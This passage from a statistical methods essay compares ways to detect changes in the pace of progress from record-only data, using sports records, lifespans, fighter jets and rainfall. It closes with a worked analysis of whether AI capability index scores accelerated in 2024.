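The theoretical case for the GEV distribution is also weaker than it looks with 241 populations. The theorem behind it requires draws from one distribution, but most countries never had a realistic chance of leading. Only five populations led the series for women at birth after 1900. It's safer to treat the GEV distribution here as a convenient description of the scatter.

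Medford also tested the model on later data and found an average error of 1.68 years for women's life expectancy at birth. Most of this error comes from the test's design. The test takes the level that a single year has a 10% chance of exceeding under the model, and compares it with the highest value over the following ten years, during which the trend rises by 2.2 years. Even a correct model would show a gap of about 1.9 years, so the test neither supports nor undermines the forecasts.

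In *Beyond the highest life expectancy*, Liu and Li extended the approach to cover both the highest and the lowest life expectancy in a group of more developed countries. A similar lower bound for a technology could help show whether the whole field had changed pace or only its leaders.

An analyst can also estimate the break dates within the extreme-value model. *Seasonal trend assessment of US extreme precipitation via changepoint segmentation* (Lee, Lee and Sukianto, 2025) does this for the heaviest daily rainfall of each season at 1,057 US weather stations. Its model has a separate trend for each season, a scale that can change over time, and sudden shifts in level at unknown dates. A penalty for each extra shift limits their number. There are too many possible sets of dates to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

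These shifts in level represent changes in measurement, such as a new rain gauge or a station that moved. Lee and colleagues warn that ignoring them can make a rising trend look like a falling one. Accounting for them increased the differences between the estimated seasonal trends. A capability index could have similar shifts when its benchmarks or inclusion rule change, and if the trend model omits them, they might look like changes in the pace of progress. Lee and colleagues checked the estimated dates of the shifts against station histories, and a dated changelog would allow the same check for a database of AI models.

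### Forecasting products with several attributes

Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) fits an envelope to products that differ in several ways at once. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) describes the method and tests it.

For each date, TFDEA builds a frontier from all the products released so far. A product is on the frontier if no weighted average of other products beats it on every attribute. Once newer products overtake it, TFDEA calculates how much it would have to improve to reach the frontier again. If all its attributes would need to be 1.5 times as high, and the products that now define that part of the frontier are on average four years newer, the frontier has improved by 10.7% a year (1.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.107). The rate of progress is the average of these yearly rates over all overtaken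 products.

Inman and colleagues used 19 US fighter jets that first flew between 1944 and 1959 to predict the first flights of seven later ones. They compared the jets on top speed, flying hours between failures, payload and missile range, which implied a rate of progress of 6.9% a year. The F-16's specifications were 3.04 times better than the 1959 frontier, an improvement that would take 16.6 years at that rate. Counting from 1955.2, the average date of the jets it was compared with, gives a forecast of late 1971, but the F-16 first flew in 1974.

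Across the seven jets, the average error was 3.7 years, compared with 6.4 for a regression on the same attributes. However, six of the seven forecasts fell between 1971 and 1978, while the actual flights of those jets ranged from 1971 to 1982. Guessing 1974 for every jet would have given an average error of 3.9 years, although nobody could have known in 1960 to choose that year. The choice of attributes also benefited from hindsight, because it came from an earlier analysis that included the later jets.

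In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014) predicted that a supercomputer would reach one exaflop between early 2021 and late 2022. Frontier did so in 2022, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* (2024). Extrapolating the 94% annual growth of the TOP500's leading machine up to June 2013 would have put this milestone in mid-2018.

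The basic method assumes a single constant rate of progress, so it has no test for a break. An analyst can calculate the rate separately before and after a candidate date, but each period may then contain only a few overtaken products. Lim and Anderson (2014), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change*, allowed different rates for different parts of the frontier, such as separate product niches, and got more accurate forecasts in six earlier applications. This shows that niches can progress at different speeds, but it doesn't show that the speed changed at some date.

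The calculation can also have no solution for a product outside the range of existing ones. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (2018) addresses this problem with a modified model. With only one attribute, such as an ECI score, the TFDEA frontier is the running maximum. The method is more useful when systems trade off capability against price or speed.

### The methods compared

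| Method | Target | Data needed | Effect of more releases of the same quality | Effect of one score that is far too high | How to test for a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken line through record holders | Best system so far | Record holders | Raises the line | Large; can also block later records | Compare with simulated series without a break |
| Quantile regression | Score that a chosen share of releases falls below | All releases | None, apart from better precision | Small | SQ or DQ test with simulated critical values |
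| Deterministic envelope | Hard upper limit | All releases, measured without error | Raises the line towards the limit | Very large; can reverse a break | No standard test; simulate |
| Stochastic frontier | Upper limit apart from error | All releases, with a longer tail below the line | None, apart from better precision | Moderate | Compare likelihoods with and without a break, using simulated thresholds |
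| Order-m frontier | Expected best of m systems | All releases, grouped by period | None if m is fixed | A fixed share of the error | Fit a broken line to the period values and resample the releases |
| Quantile frontier | Score that a chosen share of a period's releases falls below | All releases, grouped by period | None, apart from better precision | Small | Same as for the order-m frontier |
| Extreme-value regression | Distribution of the best scores in each period | Best or top few per period, and the number of attempts | Raises the line unless the model includes the number of attempts | Moderate; mainly distorts the scale and tail | Compare likelihoods with and without a break, using simulated thresholds |
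| TFDEA | Rate at which the best combinations of attributes improve | Several attributes for each product | Raises the frontier | Large | No standard test; compare rates and forecast errors before and after a date |

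## Testing for a change when only the records were kept

Quantile regression and most envelope methods need data on systems that didn't set records, but many archives omit them. For example, a sports federation publishes its world records, and a benchmark's history may list only the results that took first place. An analyst can still use the value and date of each record, and the fact that nothing released between consecutive records beat the earlier one.

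### A term for every failed attempt

Richard L. Smith built a likelihood from all this information in 1988 to forecast athletics records. Suppose release i comes out on date t_i and has the expected score

μ_i = a + b·t_i + c·max(0, t_i − T)

as in the broken-line fit. Actual scores scatter around μ_i with scale s, and the noise has density f and distribution function F. If release i sets a record, the analyst knows its exact score r_i, and the likelihood includes the record term

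(1/s)·f((r_i − μ_i)/s)

If it doesn't, the analyst knows only that it scored below the standing record, which is now r_i. The likelihood then includes the probability of that outcome, the non-record term

F((r_i − μ_i)/s)

The full likelihood is the product of these terms over all releases. To test for a break, the analyst compares the maximum likelihoods with and without one, and again uses simulated series to set the threshold.

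With Gumbel noise of known scale, the solution is easy to interpret. Let z_i = exp(−(r_i − μ_i)/s), with r_i the running maximum just after release i. When z_i is small, it is roughly the chance that one more release on that date would beat the record. The best-fitting straight trend satisfies

Σ z_i = number of records

Σ t_i·z_i = sum of the record dates

where both sums on the left run over all releases, including those that failed. The fitted trend therefore has to account for how many records there were and when they fell, given how high they were.

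### Why dropping the non-record terms biases the slope

If the noise is normal, maximizing a likelihood that contains only the record terms gives the same line as fitting least squares to the records. That line rises even if the technology makes no progress, because each record is higher than the last. Including the non-record terms corrects this, because a rising trend would make a long run without a new record unlikely.

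This table gives the slope, in points per month, for the eight invented releases from the first section, and then for two ways the next six months might pass without a record. The censored likelihood assumes Gumbel noise of scale 4.

| Data | Line through record holders | Line through monthly running maximum | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight releases in a year | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
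| Six more months, 6 failures | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Six more months, 30 failures | 1.03 | 0.79 | −0.13 |

Only the censored likelihood accounts for whether six or thirty releases failed to set a record. With four records, its standard errors are still 0.3 to 0.6 points a month. It is also wrong about the first year, when the average score was flat but the later releases varied more. Because the model assumes a constant spread, it attributes the higher records to progress.

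The men's mile shows how a list of records can hide a slowdown. According to Outside, the record fell from 3:58.0 in 1954 to 3:43.13 in 1999, about a third of a second a year. Ormerod's *Josh Kerr took the mile record* reports that it next fell in 2026, when Kerr ran 3:42.66. At the old rate, it would have been about 3:34 by then. Until Kerr's race, a line fitted only to the records did not show the slowdown, because all the evidence was in 27 years of races that set no record.

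### How many attempts there were

If the archive gives one record per period, the analyst also needs the number of attempts in each period. When n independent attempts all fail to set a record, the non-record term is F raised to the power n. With Gumbel noise, raising F to that power is equivalent to adding s·ln n to μ_i, as in extreme-value regression.

A constant number of attempts shifts only the estimated level a, so the analyst doesn't need to know that number. Growth in the number adds to the estimated slope, as it does to the frontier's slope, so the analyst needs at least a rough index of how the number of serious attempts changed.

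*Modelling Record Times in Sport with Extreme Value Methods* extends the likelihood to continuous time, for archives that give the exact date of each record but don't list the attempts. It treats strong performances as random events in time. For each period that a record stood, the likelihood includes the probability that no performance beat it. This version can also use several records from one year, which a table of annual records would not show separately.

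The same paper warns that it is hard to separate the underlying trend from the trend that record-keeping creates using records alone. For running, it also uses each year's best times. For the men's 400-metre freestyle, where no such series was available, it uses Olympic champions' times from 1912 to 2004. An AI archive could use a similar proxy, such as one developer's main model from each year, whether or not it set a record.

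Other likelihoods relax or avoid some of these assumptions. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* uses simulation to allow for attempts that depend on one another and for shifts in their average over time. Terpstra's *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* directly models the chance of a new record and the margin by which it beats the old one. This requires no assumption about the failed attempts, but the model therefore can't separate improvement in the attempts from an increase in their number.

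### A test that uses only the dates of records

Castillo-Mateo (2021), in *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records*, ignores the heights entirely. The null hypothesis is that observation t sets a record with probability

p_t = 1/t

which holds for independent draws from any one continuous distribution. The alternative is that this is true up to some date and false afterwards.

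Let N_t be the number of records among the first t observations. Under the null hypothesis its mean is E_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, and its variance V_t is the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k) for k from 1 to t. For a series of length T, the cumulative-sum statistic is

B_t = [(N_t − E_t) − (V_t/V_T)·(N_T − E_T)] / √V_T

K = the largest absolute value of B_t over all t

B_t is far from zero when the records before t and those after it depart differently from the 1/t law. The date with the largest value is the estimated break. In a long series, K follows the Kolmogorov distribution, with

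P(K ≥ x) = 2·(e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

This gives a 5% critical value of 1.36.

Suppose a series of 100 observations has four records in its first half and four in its second. The expected numbers under the null hypothesis are 4.5 and 0.7. At the midpoint, B_t is −1.47, so K is at least 1.47 and the test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.03.

In 10,000 simulated series without a change, the 5% test rejected 4.0% of the time with 50 observations, 4.3% with 100 and 4.8% with 500, so it is slightly conservative. Low power is a bigger problem than false alarms. Castillo-Mateo simulated 100 normal observations whose mean started to rise partway through. To detect the change at least 85% of the time, the test needed a rise of 0.05 standard deviations per observation if it began after observation 25, or 3.75 standard deviations by the end of the series. If the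 rise began after observation 50, it had to be 0.10 per observation, or 5 standard deviations in total.

Using parallel series makes a change much easier to detect. With 12 independent series that all change at the same time, the required rises fell to 0.02 and 0.03 per observation. Several benchmarks could serve as these series, but only if largely different systems set their records.

A single series of high records provides almost no information about a decline, because a decline can at most prevent new records after the first, and a series without a change can easily have few records too. In preliminary simulations, the test was also poor at detecting a sudden shift in the mean. It did much better when only the top few percent of the distribution drifted upwards. In that case it outperformed the Pettitt test, a common test for a change in level that uses every observation.

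Castillo-Mateo also tried giving later records more weight, because they are rarer under the 1/t law. Weighting each record indicator by the inverse of its standard deviation gave the most balanced results, but K then no longer follows the Kolmogorov distribution, so critical values must be simulated.

The Madrid temperature record from 1940 to 2019 shows how late a break can appear in records.

| Series | Break from records | Break from all values (Pettitt test) |
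|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of each year | 1990 | 1977 |
| Average of each year | 1994 | 1980 |
| 58 separate calendar days | 1977 | not applied |

The unweighted test, used in the first two rows, gave p-values of about 0.003, while the Pettitt test gave p-values below one in a million for the same two series. The estimated date always falls just before a record, so it is delayed until a new high makes the change visible. Combining 58 calendar days, chosen to be uncorrelated, removed this delay.

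### Adapting the test to steady progress

A technology that improves steadily violates the 1/t law from the start, because its record rate levels off. With Gumbel noise of scale 1 and a drift of 0.1 per release, the first 50 releases contain 7.5 records on average and the next 50 contain 4.8. A series with these averages as its record counts would have a B_t of −1.44 at the midpoint, beyond the critical value, even though its pace of improvement never changed. A significant result would therefore show only that the technology was improving.

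The null hypothesis should therefore be a steady trend. With Gumbel noise, the probability that release i sets a record is

p_i = e^(μ_i/s) / (e^(μ_1/s) + e^(μ_2/s) + … + e^(μ_i/s))

This is 1/i if all the expected scores are equal. It also allows for irregular release dates, since μ_i depends on the date. To adapt the test, an analyst could

1. fit a straight trend to the records with the censored likelihood
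2. calculate p_i for every release and use it in place of 1/t in the mean and variance
3. calculate K
4. simulate many series from the straight trend, refit each one, and compare their values of K with the observed one.

Simulation is necessary because the Kolmogorov distribution applies only if the trend is known in advance. Estimating the trend from the same records brings the expected and actual counts closer together, which makes K smaller. Simulation also works for other noise distributions.

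Even the adapted test would have limited power. In the earlier example, steady progress produces about five records in two years, and doubling the pace produces about nine in the next two. An analyst who declares an acceleration when ten or more records fall in two years would raise a false alarm less than 3% of the time but detect the doubling only about 40% of the time. The record heights contain further evidence, so when they are available and the noise distribution is reasonably well known, the censored likelihood is usually the better choice.

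### Waiting for the next record

*Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are* (Medford and Vaupel, 2019) used record dates to estimate how long Jeanne Calment's lifespan record might last. The data covered 1,943 people who reached 110 and died between 1899 and 2014. The paper applied Yang's growing-population model, which assumes that survival does not improve.

With the number of such people growing by 6.8% a year, the yearly chance of a new record levels off at about 6.3%, which implies an average wait of 15.8 years. The model predicted about eight records by the end of 2014, with a standard deviation of 2.4. There were ten, and the average wait was 11.9 years. Medford and Vaupel attribute the shorter wait partly to falling death rates, but the observed average had a standard error of 5.1 years, so the difference could also be due to chance.

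They estimated a 25% chance that Calment's record would have survived the 20.7 years since her death. Lenart and colleagues had estimated about 80% for almost the same period. The estimates differ mainly because Lenart and colleagues used the height of the record. Calment lived more than 4.75 years longer than the previous record holder, which makes her record much harder to beat than a typical one, and a model of dates alone can't take that into account.

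Medford and Vaupel also give the record almost a one in five chance of still standing in 2050, but their yearly rate implies a chance of about one in eight (0.937³², for another 32 years without a record). Both figures assume that the number of very old people keeps growing. If that number grew only as fast as the world population, at 1.3% a year, the yearly chance of a record in 2050 would be 2.5%. The model doesn't require an assumption about the shape of mortality at extreme ages, but that also means it can't be used to forecast how old the next record holder will be.

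Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, had far more records to work with. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and the dataset held 1,731 world records in 25 categories. The typical improvement shrank in a regular way as records accumulated:

log log(R_k / R_(k+1)) = α + β·log k + error

R_k is the kth record time in a category. Each category has its own α and β, but the fit assumes they vary around common averages, so the estimates for a category with few records also use data from the other categories.

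Erdil and Sevilla fitted this model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of each later improvement. The average error was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for always predicting no improvement. A related model for each category, combined with a model of the waits between records, forecast the record eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.17%, against 3.99% for assuming no change. The gain was larger for machine-learning benchmarks, where a similar model predicted the last improvement on each with an error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for predicting none.

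The models forecast typical improvements, not breaks. Some speedruns suddenly switched from slow to fast progress, but this happened too rarely to model. Only a few of the 25 series had a visible break, and none seemed to have two. The benchmark series were even shorter, with at most 14 records each, too few to tell whether improvements shrink according to a power law or exponentially.

The waits between records rule out a constant rate of attempts from an unchanging distribution. Under those conditions, the 1/n law implies that each wait would typically be about 2.7 times as long as the one before, but the actual waits were roughly constant or grew slowly. Either better attempts or more frequent ones could explain this. Erdil and Sevilla point out that a model free to vary both the rate of attempts and the tail of the distribution can fit any series of records, so a good fit is no evidence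 for such a model.

### Leaderboards that publish only the top k

Some archives keep more than the record holder but still omit most results. A list of the ten best results gives ten exact scores and an upper limit for the rest, so its likelihood has ten density terms and one term for the probability that all other results fell below the tenth-best score.

In *How Low Can The Women’s Marathon Record Go?*, Mabe and Smith (2026) fitted such a model to the times of the ten fastest women in each year's Chicago Marathon from 1998. They used the results up to 2023 to estimate the probability that the 2024 winner would run under 130 minutes, as Ruth Chepngetich did. A straight trend gave 1.1%. A trend with a break in 2016, just before Nike introduced its Vaporfly shoes, gave 25%. A break in 2013 gave 7%, and one in 2010 gave 6%. They found strong evidence for a break, but not necessarily for one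 in 2016, and the forecast depends heavily on the date.

A marathon produces a new list each year, whereas a leaderboard usually replaces its old entries. Long (2026), in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, constructed an example with 1,000 systems in which two different histories led to the same final list. The frontier came within 0.05 of its ceiling after 23 units of time in one history and after 75 in the other. Someone who saw only the final list couldn't tell when progress had levelled off, however precise the scores were.

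Repeated snapshots can narrow this down, because each one limits how high the frontier could have been on its date. In *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, Long tested a model of repeated top-k lists on 25 trajectories. The model was better than simpler ones at estimating the remaining gap to the ceiling and when the frontier levelled off. But it recovered the full path of the frontier poorly, and its uncertainty intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

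Repeated snapshots also have a less clear advantage in practice than in theory. In *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*, Long used synthetic data to test yes-or-no decisions about whether a frontier would level off within a given period. The model with repeated snapshots was right in 219 of 225 cases, but a model that used only the final snapshot did equally well in the matched comparison. On real archives from LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two public rankings of language models, the proposed model failed its prediction tests. Saving dated copies of a leaderboard preserves information about timing that nobody can recover later, but no tested method yet uses those copies to produce a reliable interval for the date of a break.

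## Worked example: did AI capability speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's September 2026 update lists 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026, including those that never set a record. Its two trend lines are based on only 23 of them. Because the table also includes the other 207, an analyst can check how much of the reported speed-up comes from the record holders alone.

### Two lines through 23 models

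The frontier among reasoning models has risen by 14.2 points a year since September 2024, 2.2 times as fast as the 6.4 points a year among non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. The reasoning trend is based on 13 record holders and the non-reasoning trend on 10. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. If that still holds, the time horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with about every nine months at the slower rate.

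The non-reasoning line follows the record holders among non-reasoning models. The last five of the ten, from Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, never led the whole index because a reasoning model was already ahead of them. A line through only the first five, which did lead it, rises by 2.3 points a year. The speed-up relative to that line would be sixfold, so using a frontier for non-reasoning models alone makes the reported acceleration smaller.

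The non-reasoning series also bends upwards, which a single slope of 6.4 doesn't show. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus (126.5). A line through the nine record holders from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by 10.8 points a year. The non-reasoning frontier had therefore sped up by spring 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out, which fits the April 2024 break in the earlier analysis.

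The boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models matters less. Epoch AI counts the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 as a reasoning model, although it doesn't reason at length before it answers. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, so it would have been the next record holder among non-reasoning models. Adding it raises the slope from 6.4 to 7.0.

### All the releases by half-year

In the next table, the upper quartile is the score that a quarter of the half-year's releases exceed. The last column gives the share of releases that scored more than 20 points below the running maximum at the end of that half-year.

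| Period | Releases | Running maximum | Upper quartile | Median | Far below the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 23 | 126.2 | 107.4 | 98.2 | 70% |
| Late 2023 | 27 | 126.2 | 116.9 | 107.4 | 44% |
| Early 2024 | 31 | 130.0 | 123.6 | 119.8 | 29% |
| Late 2024 | 31 | 142.7 | 130.9 | 127.5 | 29% |
| Early 2025 | 33 | 147.5 | 142.3 | 139.6 | 0% |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 155.1 | 149.8 | 145.0 | 0% |
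| Early 2026 | 41 | 162.5 | 154.6 | 149.4 | 2% |
| 1 July – 13 August 2026 | 17 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 155.2 | 0% |

Comparing the first half of each year with the first half of the previous year gives three yearly gains. This table adds the third- and fifth-best releases of each half-year, which weak models can't affect.

| Measure | Gain to early 2024 | Gain to early 2025 | Gain to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
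| Running maximum | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Third-best release | 12.9 | 18.8 | 12.3 |
| Fifth-best release | 16.8 | 18.1 | 13.1 |
| Upper quartile | 16.2 | 18.7 | 12.3 |
| Median | 21.6 | 19.8 | 9.7 |

The running maximum gained more than four times as much in the second year as in the first. The third-best release gained about 1.5 times as much, the fifth-best only 8% more, and the median slightly less. The acceleration in 2024 was therefore much larger at the very top than among strong models in general. In the third year, every measure gained less than in the second.

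The gap between the record and the upper quartile helps explain this. It was 18.8 points in early 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of almost everything else. By early 2024 it had shrunk to 6.4 points because other models were catching up while the record barely moved. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 made the record jump, widening the gap to 11.8 points. Six months later, the gap was down to 5.2.

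The median is a poor guide to this period because the mix of models in the index changed. In early 2023 most releases were far below the record, many of them small models with openly available weights, but by early 2025 none were that far behind. The median rose by about 20 points a year until early 2025 and by about 10 in the following year, but the loss of weak models must have inflated the earlier rate, so the drop is not good evidence of a slowdown. The later rate is probably closer to the real pace of typical models in the index, because the share of weak models has stayed near zero since early 2025. There is no comparable figure for the earlier years.

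Following the same developers over time avoids most of this problem. The next table lists the best release from each of five large developers in the first half of each year.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 128.8 | 147.5 | 161.7 |
| Google | 114.7 | 127.2 | 145.8 | 154.6 |
| Meta | 109.7 | 122.6 | 133.0 | 152.6 |
| Anthropic | – | 130.0 | 143.0 | 162.5 |
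| Alibaba | – | 125.3 | 139.6 | 153.6 |

OpenAI gained 2.6 points in the first year and 18.7 in the second. Google sped up too, from 12.5 to 18.7, but then slowed to 8.8. Meta slowed slightly in the second year and nearly doubled its pace in the third. Without OpenAI, the average gain was 12.7 points in the first year, 14.1 in the second and 15.4 in the third. That is a mild speed-up, and the first average covers only two companies. These developers are also leaders chosen with hindsight, so the table gives little information about the rest of the field.

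### Taking GPT-4 out

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is the first point on the non-reasoning line, nearly a year before the second, so it has a large effect on the slope. The earlier analysis of 17 record holders began in 2021. GPT-4 fell near the middle of the early segment in that analysis, and removing it hardly changed the result.

If that version had never come out, GPT-4's June 2023 version would have held the record with 121.9 points. The frontier would have risen by 6.4 points a year between the June version and Claude 3 Opus, instead of 0.3. GPT-4 Turbo would also have set a record in between, with 126.0. Removing one model adds two others to the frontier, so the whole line has to be fitted again.

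The next table gives this and some other variants. The last column compares each slope with the reasoning models' 14.2.

| Non-reasoning series | Record holders | Points per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| March version of GPT-4 lowered to 124.1 | 11 | 7.6 | 1.9 times |
| Without the March version | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 times |
| Only from Claude 3 Opus onwards | 9 | 10.8 | 1.3 times |
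| Without the March and June versions | 13 | 11.5 | 1.2 times |

Removing one model out of 230 eliminates about 40% of the difference between the two slopes. The last row removes both 2023 versions, counting them as one model. Its series then begins in May 2023 with Google's PaLM 2-L, whose uncertainty interval is 21 points wide, so the slope of 11.5 is uncertain.

The half-year comparison changes in the same way. Without the March version, the running maximum gains 8.1 points in the year to early 2024. Without either version, it gains 15.3 points, not much less than the 17.5 it gains the following year.

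The slope of the reasoning line is much less sensitive to which models are included. It stays between 14.0 and 15.3 if o1-mini, o1 or Claude Fable 5 is missing and the next-best models take its place. Nearly all the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up therefore comes from the early slope.

The table's date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo also needs checking. Epoch AI lists the model under 25 January 2024, but the METR data in Epoch AI's earlier analysis lists it under 6 November 2023. Using the November date lowers the slope without GPT-4's March version from 9.5 to 9.1. GPT-4 Turbo's published score missed the record by only 0.2 points. If it had scored slightly higher, GPT-4's lead would have lasted eight months instead of nearly a year.

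These small gaps matter because the early scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4's March version runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the one for Claude 3 Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9, so each is about equally likely to be the better model. GPT-4's June version scores 4.3 points below the March version, although OpenAI released it three months later. Averaging the two versions gives the 124.1 in the second row of the table. That score is well inside the March version's interval, but this change alone lowers the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.9 times.

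GPT-4 still belongs in the record. If its score is roughly right, it was the best available model in 2023, and the best available model improved very little for a year. The deletion test only checks whether the acceleration depends on one unusually good release.

### Could the whole bend be luck?

Suppose the frontier had been rising at 14.2 points a year all along and GPT-4 was an exceptional model. Extending the reasoning line back to March 2023 gives 116.0, so GPT-4 would have been 10 points above the line. With Gumbel noise of scale 4, a running maximum is that far above its average level on only about 4.5% of dates.

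GPT-4 would also have had to stay unbeaten for 50 weeks. By late February 2024, the extended line reaches 129.7, which is 3.5 points above GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, the chance that no other model passed GPT-4 in that time is about 27%. Steady frontier progress could therefore have produced this history, but only if GPT-4 was an unusual model and other developers then had a fairly unlucky year.

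These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread. In early 2023, the distance between the 80th and 90th percentiles suggests a scale of nearly 8, which would make a 10-point lead much less remarkable. That estimate comes from only a few models, and half-yearly estimates since then have ranged from about 2 to 4. Choosing to examine GPT-4 because of its long lead also introduces some selection bias.

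### The number of releases explains little

The increase from 50 releases in 2023 to 62 in 2024 raises the frontier once, by 0.9 points, under the earlier formula for a one-off change in the release rate with a scale of 4. The two published slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. A growing release rate could produce that difference only if the number of serious attempts grew sevenfold every year.

Drawing equal numbers of releases from each period gives the same answer without a formula. The first half of 2023 had 23 releases. Drawing 23 at random from the first half of each later year lowers the average best score by 0.4 points in 2024, 0.2 in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026. The three yearly gains become 3.4, 17.7 and 14.2 points, compared with 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0 in the full data. The bend in 2024 is, if anything, slightly sharper. The number of releases makes a noticeable difference only in the first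 half of 2026, when it jumped to 41.

The number of entries is a crude measure of serious attempts. The number of developers with a release within 10 points of the record might be a better one. It rose from one in early 2023 to eight in early 2024, stayed between four and six from late 2024 to early 2026, and returned to eight in July and August 2026. This count depends on the record, so it can fall just because the leader pulls ahead. Still, competition could sustain a steeper slope only if the number of serious competitors kept growing, and the count never exceeded its early 2024 level.

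A wider spread at the top is harder to rule out. The estimated scale rose from 2.7 points in early 2024 to 4.1 in early 2025, which could by itself have raised the frontier by about 5 points. But each estimate depends on the gap between roughly the fourth- and seventh-best models and has a standard error of around 60%, so the increase could easily be chance. By early 2026 the estimate had fallen back to 2.7.

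### Twenty releases without a record

Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the table on 9 June 2026, with 162.5 points. Twenty more models came out by 13 August, and none beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. Removing those twenty models would not change the published slope of 14.2.

From o1-mini to Fable 5, the frontier rose by an average of 14.9 points a year. The average falls to 13.5 if the period is extended to 13 August, because no system set a new record after Fable 5. The published line, extended to the same date, reaches 164.5, two points above the record.

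The 65 days without a record are weak evidence of a slowdown. They were longer than ten of the twelve earlier gaps between reasoning records, but two gaps in 2024 and early 2025 lasted about 100 days. The pause looks more unusual when measured in releases. In 2026, through Fable 5, four of 38 releases set records. At that rate, the chance of twenty failures in a row is about 11%. The evidence is even weaker if several of the failures were small models that nobody expected to lead.

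Meanwhile, the rest of the field improved. The median score of the 17 models released after 1 July was 155.2, almost 6 points above the median for the first half of the year. The period is too short to estimate the size of the gain reliably, but the increase doesn't look like a general slowdown.

The pause ended on 16 September, when Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The line fitted to the records up to June gives 165.8 for that date. Anyone who had declared a trend break in August would have had to withdraw the claim a month later.

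The leader varied by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November was well above the line's value of about 168 for the middle of that month, and almost exactly at the upper limit of the 90% prediction interval for the next record holder. One score near the edge of an interval is no evidence of a new acceleration. The score also may not be comparable with older ones, because the index moved to its Bayesian model on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A proper comparison would need scores for the September and November models on one scale, and the release dates of the models in between that did not set a record.

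### Which explanations the table can separate

The table largely rules out the number of releases as the cause of the 2024 bend and indicates that small models affected only the lower measures. Weak models probably inflated early gains in the median and, to a lesser extent, the upper quartile. The steady rise of those two measures before 2025 could therefore hide a real acceleration among serious models.

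The fifth-best release avoids that problem but is sensitive to models missing from the table. In early 2023 it was Meta's LLaMA-65B, 16.5 points below the record. The table contains no Anthropic model from before July 2023, and if a few models at that level are missing, the starting score is too low and the first year's gain is too large. If the fifth-best score in early 2023 was really 3 points higher, the gain that year was 13.8 points, and the next year's gain of 18.1 points was a 1.3-fold speed-up.

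There is good evidence that the top scores really jumped in late 2024. o1-mini, released in September, beat the previous record by 6.6 points, and the lower end of its interval was 3 points above that record. In December, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model, and their intervals don't overlap. Measurement error can't plausibly explain gaps this large, though it can explain why GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are hard to rank. The line for reasoning models starts about 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, whether or not GPT-4 is included in the non-reasoning group.

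A lasting change in slope is less certain. Excluding GPT-4's head start, the reasoning frontier has risen 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the non-reasoning one, and that comparison covers less than two years of non-reasoning models. The most defensible reading is a one-off jump of about 5 points plus a modest lasting speed-up. The published factor of 2.2 correctly compares the slopes of the two lines, but much of it comes from the year when no model beat GPT-4.

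The table doesn't show whether GPT-4 was that far ahead or whether its score is a few points too high. More benchmark results for the March and June versions would help, if anyone can still run them. The table also doesn't show what made the newer models better. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI cautions that the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because several changes came within a few months of one another. At about the time models began to write out their reasoning, developers were also using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

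The measuring scale might also have contributed. The running maximum rose from 130.0 to 142.7 in late 2024, its largest half-yearly increase. The upper quartile had its largest increase in the next half-year, from 130.9 to 142.3, which is almost the same range. The median rose from 127.5 to 139.6 in that half-year. The reasoning method could have produced this pattern by raising the leading developers' scores across this range first and the others' later. But the same pattern would appear if the index exaggerates differences between roughly 130 and 142 points, because every group of models would seem to speed up as it passed through that range.

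Final scores alone can't distinguish these two possibilities. An analyst could refit the index with a differently shaped curve, or with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024, and check whether the steps between 130 and 142 remain as large.
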